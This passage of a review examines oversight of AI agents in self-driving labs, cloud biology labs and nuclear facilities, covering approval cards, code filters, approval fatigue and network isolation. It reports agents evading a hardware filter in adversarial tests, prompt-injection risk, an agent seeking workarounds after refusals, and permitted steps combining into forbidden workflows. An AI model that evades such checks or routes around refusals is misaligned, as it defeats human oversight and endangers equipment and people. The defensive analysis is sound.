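A self-driving laboratory can take hundreds of small steps in one experiment, too many for a person to approve carefully. Three designs published in 2026 address this problem in different ways. At the University of Toronto, a researcher approves limits for a whole series of measurements in advance. *Safe-SDL*, a framework from several Chinese institutions, turns a laboratory's physical limits into conditions that a program can check. At Duke University, a filter simulates the agent's code before that code can reach a quantum physics experiment. All three put a check between the agent and the equipment, as the proposed gateway at the Advanced Photon Source would.

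### One approval for a series of measurements

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto system. Its agent uses an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass. The team tested which of six oxidants, each at four strengths, produced the most of a known dye. People prepared the reactions by hand in 28 wells of a plate, including four controls. The agent chose which wells to measure and interpreted the results.

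The agent drafts an approval card for a series of measurements, which the team calls a campaign. The card lists the objective, the wells the agent may measure, the instrument method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. Each injection sends a tiny amount from one well through the instrument. The researcher can approve or deny the card. Once the researcher approves it and separately switches on "Agent execution", the agent needs no further sign-off. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

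Within the approved limits, the agent chooses the order of the wells, repeats failed measurements and decides when it has answered the question. It can't approve a campaign, add wells, exceed the budget, open projects its user can't access, delete records or change the history of its own tool calls. The laboratory's own services control the experiment database, the list of approved methods, the queue and the instrument reservation.

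Suppose the agent requests one injection from well E4. Software on the laboratory server checks that the emergency stop is off, the campaign is active, E4 is on the card and not already in the queue, the budget has injections left, and the method matches. The database service confirms that the sample exists in a project the user may access, then creates a record for the measurement. A program on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument, checks the method against its own list and adds the run to the queue. When the result arrives, a background program gives it to the agent, which chooses the next well.

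If E4 were not on the card, the laboratory server would reject the request before it reached the instrument's computer. The agent would get an error message giving the reason and could choose another well. As described, the limits on wells and injections apply only on that server, which also runs the agent. A fault there could let extra measurements through, although the instrument's computer would still reject an unapproved method.

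### Twelve refusals and a changed budget

The agent made 465 tool calls during the Toronto campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an injection requested before the researcher had enabled agent execution. Most of the others were scheduling conflicts, such as a full queue, a well already waiting or an instrument in use by another session. None involved a forbidden well or an exhausted budget, so the campaign didn't test those limits.

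The budget was easier to change than the design intended. About 20 minutes after approving the card, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. This change was legitimate, but anything with write access to that record can change the limit without approval.

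The budget also didn't cover 11 single injections that the agent had submitted by another route before the researcher approved the campaign. A facility that wants to cap an agent's total use of an instrument should count requests from both routes.

A tight budget may do little harm to the scientific results. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits. In all 14 campaigns with at least eight injections, the agent found the best of the 28 wells. That result comes from one plate and one model, but it suggests that a laboratory could start with a low limit and raise it when the agent gives a good reason.

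Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop during the physical campaign. It is designed to block new submissions but let an injection in progress finish. They also note that their checks control which actions reach the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. This limitation matters less while people mix the reactions and the agent only measures them, but the team's next step is to let the agent choose which reactions to prepare.

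### Safe-SDL: limits that a program can check

*Safe-SDL* (2026) describes the state of a laboratory as a list of numbers, x, which includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the contents of each container. Each safety rule becomes a function c(x) that must not exceed zero. For a water bath with a limit of 80 °C, the rule is

c(x) = T − 80 ≤ 0,

where T is the temperature. Other rules can keep incompatible substances apart or a robot arm out of a certain area. The laboratory is within its operating limits only when it meets every condition.

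A bath at 79 °C with its heater at full power will soon pass the 80 °C limit, so the controller must check more than the present temperature. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach a boundary. If h = 80 − T is the remaining margin, h may shrink no faster than γh, where γ is a constant chosen for the equipment. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the bath may warm by 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, but by only 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C. The controller always picks the safe command closest to the agent's request, so if the agent asks for 1 °C per minute, the controller allows it at 60 °C and reduces it to 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C.

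For larger operations, the software follows a fixed sequence: it records the request, locks the equipment, simulates the whole operation, checks the simulated result against the conditions, carries out the operation and confirms the final state with sensors. A failure at any stage aborts the operation. The idea comes from databases, which can undo a failed transaction. A laboratory can't always do this, for example after mixing two liquids.

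The mathematical guarantee holds only if the equations describe the equipment correctly and the sensors work. Self-driving laboratories are often built to explore new reactions, and *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that these may need cautious assumptions about heat until someone has measured them.

The framework has had little testing as a whole. The paper is Version 1.0 and leaves deployment results to later versions. Its evidence consists of benchmarks showing that language models miss laboratory hazards, plus examples from existing systems that use some of the same ideas. One example is Osprey's earlier planner, which its developers have since replaced. The benchmarks support the case for checks outside the model, but they don't show that this combination of checks prevents accidents.

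### A filter for code the agent writes itself

The Duke experiment holds charged atoms in place with electric fields and controls them with lasers. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent to write new control programs for the experiment instead of choosing from a fixed set of routines, but untested code can damage the apparatus.

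Every tool call therefore needs a token tied to its exact contents. To get one for a program, the agent submits the code to the filter, which screens it for forbidden operations and runs it on a simulated copy of the hardware. The filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse in the simulation with limits that an operator has set for that device. It issues a single-use token if everything is within the limits, and refuses the program if anything exceeds them. If a program uses a device with no limits on file, or the simulation is inconclusive, the filter blocks the program and refers it to the operator.

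A person must issue a token before the agent can take a sensitive action, such as switching off the field that holds the atoms, which would lose them all. Unlike the automatic tokens, these can allow several uses and remain valid across sessions until someone revokes them, so an operator has to remember which ones are still active. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

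The filter protects hardware but does not check whether an experiment makes sense. It also can't establish that a program is safe if later steps depend on a measurement taken partway through, because the simulation follows only one possible result. The filter rejects such programs when it detects them, which rules out some useful experiments. Even so, the agent built a series of five calibrations and needed an operator's advice on only one.

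Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes or misreads hostile text, then tested it against an agent that deliberately tries to get around it. They ran 1,932 programs and about 250 other tests on a second experiment, at the University of Maryland. The filter rejected every straightforward request that exceeded a configured limit. No test reused a spent token or altered the log. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration programs, so the false refusal rate for similar programs is probably below 0.5%.

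Some programs written to evade the filter got through. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the code screen, differences between the simulation and the real devices, and one route that bypassed the review. They plan to close that route and replace the list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones. The tests are good evidence that the filter protects against accidental errors, but until those changes are made, a laboratory shouldn't rely on it alone against a capable hijacked or misaligned agent.

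| | Toronto system | *Safe-SDL* | Duke filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person approves | The limits of one campaign | Anything from every step to occasional reviews, depending on the level of autonomy | Sensitive actions, and the limits for each device |
| What the agent chooses | Which permitted wells to measure, and in what order | Plans within the operating limits | The control code itself |
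| What software checks | Wells, budget, method and instrument availability | Physical state, before and during an operation | Each hardware command, in simulation |
| Testing | One physical campaign and 23 simulated ones | No deployment results for the whole framework | Calibrations on one experiment, hostile tests on another |

### Approving every step

Step-by-step approval works only if people read each request, though it seems the most cautious rule. The Toronto agent submitted 31 injections in all, and several such agents at one facility could easily generate hundreds of approval requests a day.

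The best data on how people respond to approval prompts come from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more worrying controlled study, researchers replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

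An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic sells that reviewer as part of its product. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so a scientist guarding an expensive instrument would probably take more care. But the decline over a session suggests a risk for any laboratory that expects one person to approve steps all day.

People may turn off approval prompts that become a nuisance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had enabled automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or habit rather than growing trust. A laboratory therefore shouldn't widen an agent's permissions just because staff have approved its last hundred requests.

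### Would narrower requests help?

Supporters of human approval can reply that these prompts were hard to judge and that people would do better with narrow requests whose effects are clear. Some evidence supports this. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in simulated office work. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect with earlier steps approved 24%.

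Most of the improvement came from showing more information. A plain log with the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the better prompt could be chance. The better prompt also roughly doubled the typical decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds. People using it still approved nearly one in four unsafe requests, so software still needs to enforce firm limits.

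A short request can also authorise a wide range of actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The request "Measure well E4 once with the approved method" is narrow because a chemist can tell from it what will happen.

### Approving a campaign or only the irreversible steps

A reviewer who approves a campaign needs to concentrate only once, before the work starts. People seem to take approving a plan more seriously than approving a single action. In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed but only 3% of single actions, though many of those rejections may have been about preferences rather than safety.

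Setting rules in advance doesn't always improve protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three approval methods in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Participants who wrote standing rules blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond their request than participants who approved every action, a difference of 20 percentage points. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to answer prompts for most decisions, and they often said yes.

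The Toronto card avoids that problem because it has no "ask" setting. Software either allows a measurement or refuses it. But a mistake on the card applies to every measurement that follows, and the card works only as well as the checks that enforce it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about commercial agents, whose methods for reducing permission prompts either let the agent do more unchecked or depend on a correctly configured sandbox.

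A laboratory can instead require approval only for irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much harm they could do, and warns that the sorting has to be accurate. This works well at Duke, where few actions need a person's approval. In chemistry, the laboratory would again have to approve almost everything, because a robot can't take a reagent back out of a mixture and so almost every preparation step is irreversible.

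Approval therefore has to depend on the likely harm as well as on whether a step can be undone. Adding water to one of 50 spare samples and using the last of a rare sample are both irreversible, but only the second matters much. A sensible arrangement would be one card for the routine work and a separate approval for the few steps where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Broken doors and wrong results

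First-hand public accounts of accidents in automated chemistry laboratories are scarce. The clearest comes from the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where a robot arm places vials inside a device that doses powders. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the device's glass door broke more than once because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it. An agent that writes control code could make the same mistake.

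Wattoo and colleagues built a program that checks each command against rules, such as never moving an arm into a device with a closed door. They asked a colleague to introduce bugs into experiment scripts on a test bench with cheaper robots and mock equipment. The program caught every door error but missed a collision between two arms whose commands were each valid on their own. Each arm had its own coordinate system, and converting between them left an average error of 3 cm. The team solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or giving each its own space.

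Wrong results can be harder to notice than physical damage. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Google that diluted dyes with a pipetting robot. Each step should have halved the concentration, but for most of the dyes it fell by a factor of only about 1.4 or 1.5. The agent noticed the error and suspected poor mixing. An operator watched the video and found dense dye staying at the bottom of the wells and some pipette tips pressing against the well floors. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, the factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

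In another test by Delley and colleagues, the simulation caught an error before it happened. The agent planned to lower eight pipettes into a trough at once, but the pipettes spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The researchers used only dye and water, so neither error could have hurt anyone. The two cases suggest that simulation is good at catching impossible movements but can miss faults in how liquids behave.

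A better-known dispute concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes new materials and identifies them with X-rays. Critics questioned whether its automated X-ray analysis was reliable. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a correction published in 2026 upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and marked four as inconclusive. It also narrowed the claim of novelty to mean that the materials were new to the laboratory's prediction system. A second laboratory that had built on one of the four inconclusive results could have wasted months.

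Agents may also explain away signs of an error. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a purely computational search for materials in which at least ten agents recorded something odd about a top-ranked material. They treated the oddities as reasons for its exceptional performance, but its database entry was faulty.

There appears to be no detailed first-hand account of a fire that an AI agent caused in a chemistry laboratory. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* discusses accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures, but mainly as risks to prepare for. *Safe-SDL* lists overheated reactions, robot collisions and mixed-up materials among reported incidents without giving a source for each. With so few accounts, nobody can estimate how often such accidents happen, and the lack of reports may only mean that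 laboratories don't publish them. *Safe-SDL* proposes an international reporting system like aviation's, which would help.

### The same agent in a second laboratory

Each of these designs protects one laboratory's equipment. The Duke filter ran at two universities, but as separate installations, and the Maryland test involved no trapped atoms. The two installations show that other laboratories with the same control system could install their own copy, but not what happens when one agent holds permissions at both universities.

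An agent refused at one laboratory may try the other. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that kept looking for another approach after several refusals. If the second laboratory has looser or different limits, its software could approve the same work without anyone there knowing about the refusal. Sharing records of refusals would help, particularly with laboratories that take orders from remote customers.

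Permitted steps can also cause harm when combined, as with the agent that summarised a confidential document and sent the summary outside. Hossain and colleagues built a monitoring program that tracks where each file came from, and it detected 89% of violations in a separate test. The program needs a record of every step, but two laboratories that keep separate records would each have only part of the history.

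The missing information may include the physical state of equipment or samples. The Duke filter checks a program's commands but relies on earlier programs, or the operator, to have left the equipment in an acceptable state. That is reasonable when every program passes through the same filter, but a chemistry laboratory has no such assurance about a sample prepared elsewhere. *Safe-SDL* recommends checking incoming materials and shared procedures, but leaves the design of linked laboratories to future research.

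Toronto's emergency stop, like AEGIS's response on a supercomputer, is local. It applies to one project's workspace, so staff at a second laboratory would need to know which jobs came from the agent and have the authority to cancel them.

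## Biology cloud laboratories and remote orders

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. The customer describes an experiment through the laboratory's software, robots carry out most of the work, and the customer downloads the results. An AI agent can use the same software, so it can start physical work on equipment that the agent's operators don't own.

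This arrangement puts the agent and the equipment in different organisations. The laboratory can refuse an order even if the agent's operators have allowed it, but it knows much less about the agent than a university knows about an agent running on its own server.

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, distinguishes providing information from carrying out experiments, which it calls the execution layer, and calls for more oversight of the execution layer. At a cloud laboratory, that oversight can begin when a customer opens an account and continue until the lab sends out the results.

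### Six places to refuse an order

Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, describe how an order usually proceeds. The customer creates a profile with personal information, a company or university affiliation and payment details, then plans the experiment in the laboratory's software. The customer may send samples or use the laboratory's own stock. While the robots work, the customer can often watch the data arrive and adjust the experiment. Afterwards the laboratory provides a report and sometimes ships products back.

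The laboratory can refuse at six points:

| Access check | What the laboratory examines | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Account vetting | Name, affiliation and payment | The university doesn't recognise the applicant |
| Order format | Whether the equipment can run the order | A well would overflow |
| Protocol review | What the whole experiment would do | The work is outside the customer's approved project |
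| Materials supply | Which samples and reagents the order needs | A reagent isn't on the approved list |
| Staff handling | What people are about to load | A label doesn't match the order |
| Release of results | Who receives the data or products, and where | A shipment lacks an export licence |

Laboratories usually vet a customer's account before they know what the customer will order. They check the format of every order, but their machines may be able to run an experiment that the laboratory should decline.

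Protocol review addresses that problem but reduces customers' privacy, which was one of the original attractions of cloud laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) listed privacy as a selling point because a cloud laboratory doesn't necessarily know what experiments its customers are running, whereas a contract research company has to be told. Since then, at least some providers have begun to screen the types of experiment they accept, according to Brockmann and colleagues.

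Reviewers also need to look at an order as a whole. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) presents a program that converts orders from several formats into one map of the workflow and checks it against a laboratory's policies. The program is a hackathon prototype, so it shows that someone can build such a tool quickly but provides little evidence of how many bad orders it would catch.

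Materials are a useful place for a check because an agent can't obtain physical reagents through software alone. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order for synthetic DNA reveals both what someone wants and who wants it. A check by an outside supplier can still work when the laboratory's own review fails. But the Belfer Center at Harvard notes that American rules on screening DNA orders do not bind all private suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a similar gap for laboratories, which are overseen through a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance.

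Changes made during a run need the same checks as the original order. Otherwise a customer could get approval for one experiment and end up running another, perhaps by mistake. An agent that watches the data and adjusts the experiment every few minutes would make many more changes than a person, so the laboratory would need to automate the routine checks or limit how often the agent can make changes.

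### GPT-5 places its orders

In a project announced in February 2026, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The test protein was harmless and easy to measure because it glows green. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

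OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds and explains that the larger totals cover everything the team ran. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

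GPT-5 filled in what was effectively an order form for each plate, listing the mixtures and the volume of each ingredient. A validation program checked the plate's layout, the controls, the number of copies of each mixture, and whether each ingredient was available in a permitted volume. Ginkgo's software, not GPT-5, then converted the accepted forms into robot instructions, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. Some designs failed validation, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed.

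The narrow form mattered more once GPT-5 gained access to the internet and a computer in the fourth round. A prompt injection on a web page could have made GPT-5 waste plates and ingredients or produce misleading results, but GPT-5 could not have used the form to request a different kind of experiment. The validation program did not limit what GPT-5 could do with its computer and internet connection, so those needed separate controls.

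Two flawed plates out of 480 passed the check. In one, GPT-5 changed a volume that should have stayed fixed, so the wells received more liquid than intended. The team then added a check to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two ingredients in each well, and no protein formed. Passing flawed plates less than 1% of the time is a good result for a check of this kind, although the count includes only the flaws that people found afterwards.

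### What people still did

Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said in an interview that people chose the problem, the objective and the limits on the experiments (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). Ginkgo's staff also prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and tested by hand which solutions the equipment could dispense accurately.

When GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients, the team bought those that were commercially available and added them to the permitted list for later rounds. This is a sensible division of authority for a cloud laboratory, because an agent can request something new but cannot obtain it itself.

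Human involvement also makes it hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. At about the same time, Ginkgo improved the DNA and the cell extract used in the reactions. Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. The $422 figure comes from additional tests of the winning recipes in small tubes that people prepared by hand.

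Ginkgo's other customers were using the same machines. The reactions normally sat in an incubator for 20 hours, but during busy periods they could stay there for 30. An agent that floods a laboratory with valid orders could therefore affect other people's experiments without gaining access to them. A cap on each customer's share of the equipment would limit the problem and be easier to enforce than a judgement about whether the orders are worthwhile.

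### The intrusion at Oxford

Order checks don't stop an intruder who reaches the equipment without placing an order. In February 2021, Forbes reported that hackers had broken into systems at the University of Oxford's Division of Structural Biology, which was studying the coronavirus. The affected systems included machines used to prepare biochemical samples.

Oxford confirmed the intrusion and said it had contained the problem. Clinical research was unaffected because none took place in that part of the university. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre investigated the incident. It is unclear from public accounts whether the intruders altered any experiments.

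No AI agent was involved, and Oxford's division was not a cloud laboratory. But cloud laboratories have more to protect in one place, since Brockmann and colleagues note that their software may store data from every customer's experiments. A laboratory's instruments should accept commands only from its order system, over a network that customers can't reach directly. If an agent can only submit orders, someone who steals its customer login can still place bad orders but can't operate a pump directly.

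### A handful of laboratories or a hundred

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories vary widely. The writer Rob Reid has suggested that there are dozens, perhaps a hundred. *Terrorism Risk Management*, a web page by the American research organisation RAND, lists an April 2025 survey of 15 cloud laboratories around the world and how people might misuse them. Only a handful, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo, are general-purpose laboratories where an outside scientist can buy experiments.

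Counts of cloud laboratories seem to differ mostly because they use different definitions. Some include automated laboratories that serve only their owners, and others include specialised companies that sell one kind of test. The smallest count is probably the most relevant today for limiting what an agent can reach, because an agent can't place an order with a laboratory that has no outside customers. That could change quickly if private laboratories start selling their spare capacity.

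People also disagree about how much these laboratories can do. Brockmann and colleagues report that some techniques still lack suitable robots, and that customers need laboratory experience to design an experiment and anticipate where it may fail. The 2026 position paper likewise finds that agents are good at planning and coordinating work but struggle with hands-on skills and ambiguous physical results. The Ginkgo project is consistent with this finding because it repeated one well-understood procedure thousands of times, with experienced staff nearby.

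Starting work at a cloud laboratory still involves a lot of contact with its staff. Emerald's contracts reportedly start at more than $250,000 a year, and each provider uses its own software for describing experiments. These hurdles slow legitimate customers, but they also give staff time to ask questions and make it harder for an agent set up at one laboratory to order from another. Providers will need to replace these accidental safeguards as they make their services easier to use.

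Two RAND researchers, Lee and Del Castello, argued in November 2024 that cloud laboratories should standardise their biosecurity measures. The case for this is stronger when one agent has accounts at several laboratories, because strict checks at two don't make up for weak checks at a third. Common minimum standards would raise the weakest protections while leaving each laboratory free to refuse more requests. They don't require common software, which would carry its own risk. Carnegie Mellon University's cloud laboratory, for example, is based on Emerald's platform, so a flaw in that platform could affect both laboratories.

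### Who the customer is

When an agent places an order, the customer could be the agent, the researcher whose account it uses, or the institution that employs the researcher. The laboratory needs to know about all three. The institution can confirm that the researcher works there and take responsibility for the bill, the researcher can explain what the experiment is for, and someone may need to shut off the agent.

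*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes customer checks for AI tools used in biology, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. In the first of three tiers, research institutions vouch for their users. The paper favours checking and monitoring users because it argues that restrictions based on a request's content are poorly suited to biology, where software can't yet reliably predict what a new design will do.

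Cloud laboratories could use a similar system of institutional vouching, but Brockmann and colleagues question how well a laboratory could verify the affiliations that customers give. Even a perfect check would establish only that the researcher is genuine. A hijacked agent would order from the same researcher's account, so vouching can't replace protocol review.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to better vetting. Acelas and colleagues compared five language models with human screeners on 41 customer profiles paired with simulated DNA orders. The best model passed about 90% of the checks, and the human screeners passed about 80%. Having AI gather the information and a person review the result cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18. But these checks were designed for human customers, and an agent has no publications or employment history to look up.

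According to Brockmann and colleagues, sign-up usually records a person, an affiliation and a means of payment. If the laboratory also followed the six cyber agencies' advice to give each agent its own key, it could attach a list of permitted experiments and a spending limit to that key, and block a failed agent while its user continued to work. If the agent used the researcher's login instead, the laboratory would have to lock out both, and staff might hesitate to do that over a minor alarm.

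A separate key would also make the records more useful. Automated laboratories log every action, but the logs don't record what anyone intended. Brockmann and colleagues point out that in many countries a criminal case over an export violation requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when nobody was involved after the initial programming. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, describes accountability as diffuse when agents act across institutions, and doesn't settle who should be responsible for an agent's decision. A laboratory could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the institution to name a responsible person before its agent places any orders.

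### Orders at other laboratories

A cloud laboratory normally has no record of what an agent has ordered elsewhere. Suppose a researcher's grant pays for ten plates, and her agent has accounts at three laboratories that each allow ten. The agent could order 30 plates without exceeding any laboratory's limit. Federated logins would not solve this, because they carry no record of earlier orders.

The researcher's university can more easily notice the combined orders. If all three accounts draw on one purchasing system, that system can block the eleventh plate without any laboratory seeing another's orders. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous purchasing and tying access to verified users and purposes. A spending limit would cap how much work an agent could order across all three sites, though it wouldn't reveal whether the experiments were harmful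 in combination.

The company that runs the model may also be able to see an agent's requests to several laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, recommends monitoring an agent's tool calls, data access and sequences of actions, because a single exchange may not contain the relevant signs. For higher-risk work, it suggests access restrictions, extra authorisation, logging and human review. Such monitoring could catch a pattern that no single laboratory would notice. It wouldn't cover agents running on models that users have downloaded, and it would give AI companies a detailed view of their customers' research.

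### What laboratories could share

The Frontier Model Forum also calls for stronger information sharing between AI developers, toolmakers, governments and researchers, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends incident reporting. Cloud laboratories could do anything from issuing a warning about one stolen credential to keeping a joint database of every order. A database would be the most informative, since reviewers could look at an agent's work at several sites together.

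Scientists have good reasons to object to a joint database of orders. An order can reveal an unpublished idea, and a series of orders can reveal a company's whole research programme. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that states or companies may target automated research facilities for espionage. A joint database would let intruders steal secrets from many laboratories in one place, and competitors might not trust whoever operated it. Personal information is also a concern, and the community roadmap reports that the use of self-driving laboratories and their chat interfaces has already led to unintended disclosures.

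Sharing only refusals would reveal less, but most refusals have innocent causes. At Toronto they were mainly scheduling conflicts, and at Ginkgo the validation program rejected designs that the robots couldn't run. Suppose one order in 10,000 is harmful and a screening program wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 orders, the program would raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most one harmful order. If laboratories shared every flag automatically, honest researchers could be turned away everywhere because of one program's mistake. A person should therefore review each flag before the laboratory shares it, and the researcher should be able to see and correct the report.

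Alternatively, the researcher's institution could issue a portable credential, a signed statement of who the researcher is and what kinds of work they may order. Each laboratory would check the credential and then apply its own rules. The laboratories wouldn't need to exchange research plans, but they would need a way to learn that an institution had withdrawn a credential, preferably within minutes, because an agent can place many orders before anyone reads an e-mail about the withdrawal.

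Laboratories could begin by warning each other about stolen keys and hijacked agents. A warning need only give the key's number, the time of the incident and a contact at the laboratory that noticed it, with nothing about the customer's research. Each recipient could suspend the key, check its own recent orders and stop any that hadn't started. This would work only if the agent used a recognisable identity at every site. If it had a different login at each laboratory, the researcher's institution would have to keep a list of the logins and pass on the warning itself.

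## Nuclear facilities: security zones and one-way links

Unlike a cloud laboratory, the most important systems at a nuclear facility should accept no instructions from outside. Operators put these systems behind several network boundaries, the strictest of which let data out but not in. This is the strictest published model of network separation. It predates AI agents but is relevant to any platform that connects them to reactor and weapons laboratories, as the Genesis Mission intends to do.

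### Levels and zones

The international version of the model is in the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021). Operators first list the facility's functions, such as shutting down the reactor, controlling the doors or paying the staff. They then give each function a security level based on the worst that could happen if someone compromised it. The guidance's example has five levels, and level 1 is the strictest.

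A zone is a group of systems with the same level and protection requirements. Several zones can have the same level. For example, two shutdown systems that back each other up may both be at level 1 but in separate zones, so that one failure doesn't disable both. A zone takes the level of its most critical function. If a canteen menu ran on the same system as a level 2 function, the menu would need level 2 protection too.

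| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Very few, ideally one per system | Many, which may share a system |
| Connections to other zones | As few as possible | Few restrictions |
| Location | A tightly controlled area of the plant | Possibly an office, a data centre or a cloud service |

Security levels rank systems by the harm they could cause, so two laboratories at level 4 could share a zone, and an agent that failed in one could then reach the other. The IAEA allows separate zones for systems run by different departments. A site with agents in several laboratories should probably give each laboratory its own zone, even where the hazards are similar.

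Zone boundaries combine physical barriers, such as locked cabinets and blocked ports, with firewalls and other controls on data. They are meant to stop both attacks and errors, including an agent's mistakes, from spreading, especially into a stricter zone. An outside attacker would have to get through several layers to reach level 1, and monitoring at levels 4 and 5 could give staff time to respond first.

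Each added zone creates more possible connections to review. Five zones have 10 possible connections between pairs, and 20 zones have 190. Most pairs will need no connection, but someone has to decide whether each pair needs one and keep checking that the decision still holds. Putting many functions on one system reduces the number of zones, but makes each zone more complex and harder to protect. The IAEA expects designers to go through several rounds before they find a good balance.

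### What a one-way link guarantees

Data should flow from stricter zones to less strict ones. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop (2003), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or have "send-only" communication. Under this rule, a reactor can send temperature readings to an office, but the office can't send commands back.

A firewall can enforce the same direction in software, but an administrator may misconfigure it and an intruder may change its settings. A one-way link, or data diode, enforces it in hardware. In a typical design, the sending side has a transmitter and no receiver, so there is no physical path for a reply. If a hijacked agent in the office obtained an administrator's password for the reactor's control system, it could not use the password over this link because it would have no way to send it.

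That guarantee covers only the direction of data on one link. There may still be another route into the same network, and the diode will transmit a false reading or a secret document as easily as a correct temperature. The Australian Signals Directorate lists data diodes and content filters as separate components of systems that connect networks with different sensitivities.

A one-way link does not protect the receiving side from bad data. If a faulty sensor in the reactor building reports the wrong temperature, an agent in a chemistry laboratory may use that reading to plan its next experiment. The sensor's blast radius then includes the laboratory, even though the link prevents the laboratory from affecting the sensor.

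The right direction for a one-way link depends on what it protects. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes leaks from a more secure network to a less secure one as the main risk to classified information, but notes that networks needing high integrity and availability also require separation. An organisation protecting secrets would point the link inward, so that data can enter the classified network but not leave. At a reactor, the same arrangement would keep data private but let commands in. A nuclear laboratory with both secrets and dangerous equipment can't protect both with a single one-way link, so it has to isolate the network completely or filter what goes out.

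One-way links also lose data more easily, because the receiver can't request a missing message again. If an instrument sends one reading per second and the link loses one in 10,000, about nine readings a day would disappear. Sending every reading twice would reduce the loss to roughly one every three years, if the losses were independent. That is good enough for monitoring, but an experiment that needs a reply from outside can't use the link.

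### The contractor's line at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. NRC (2003) described the case that August in a notice to other plants.

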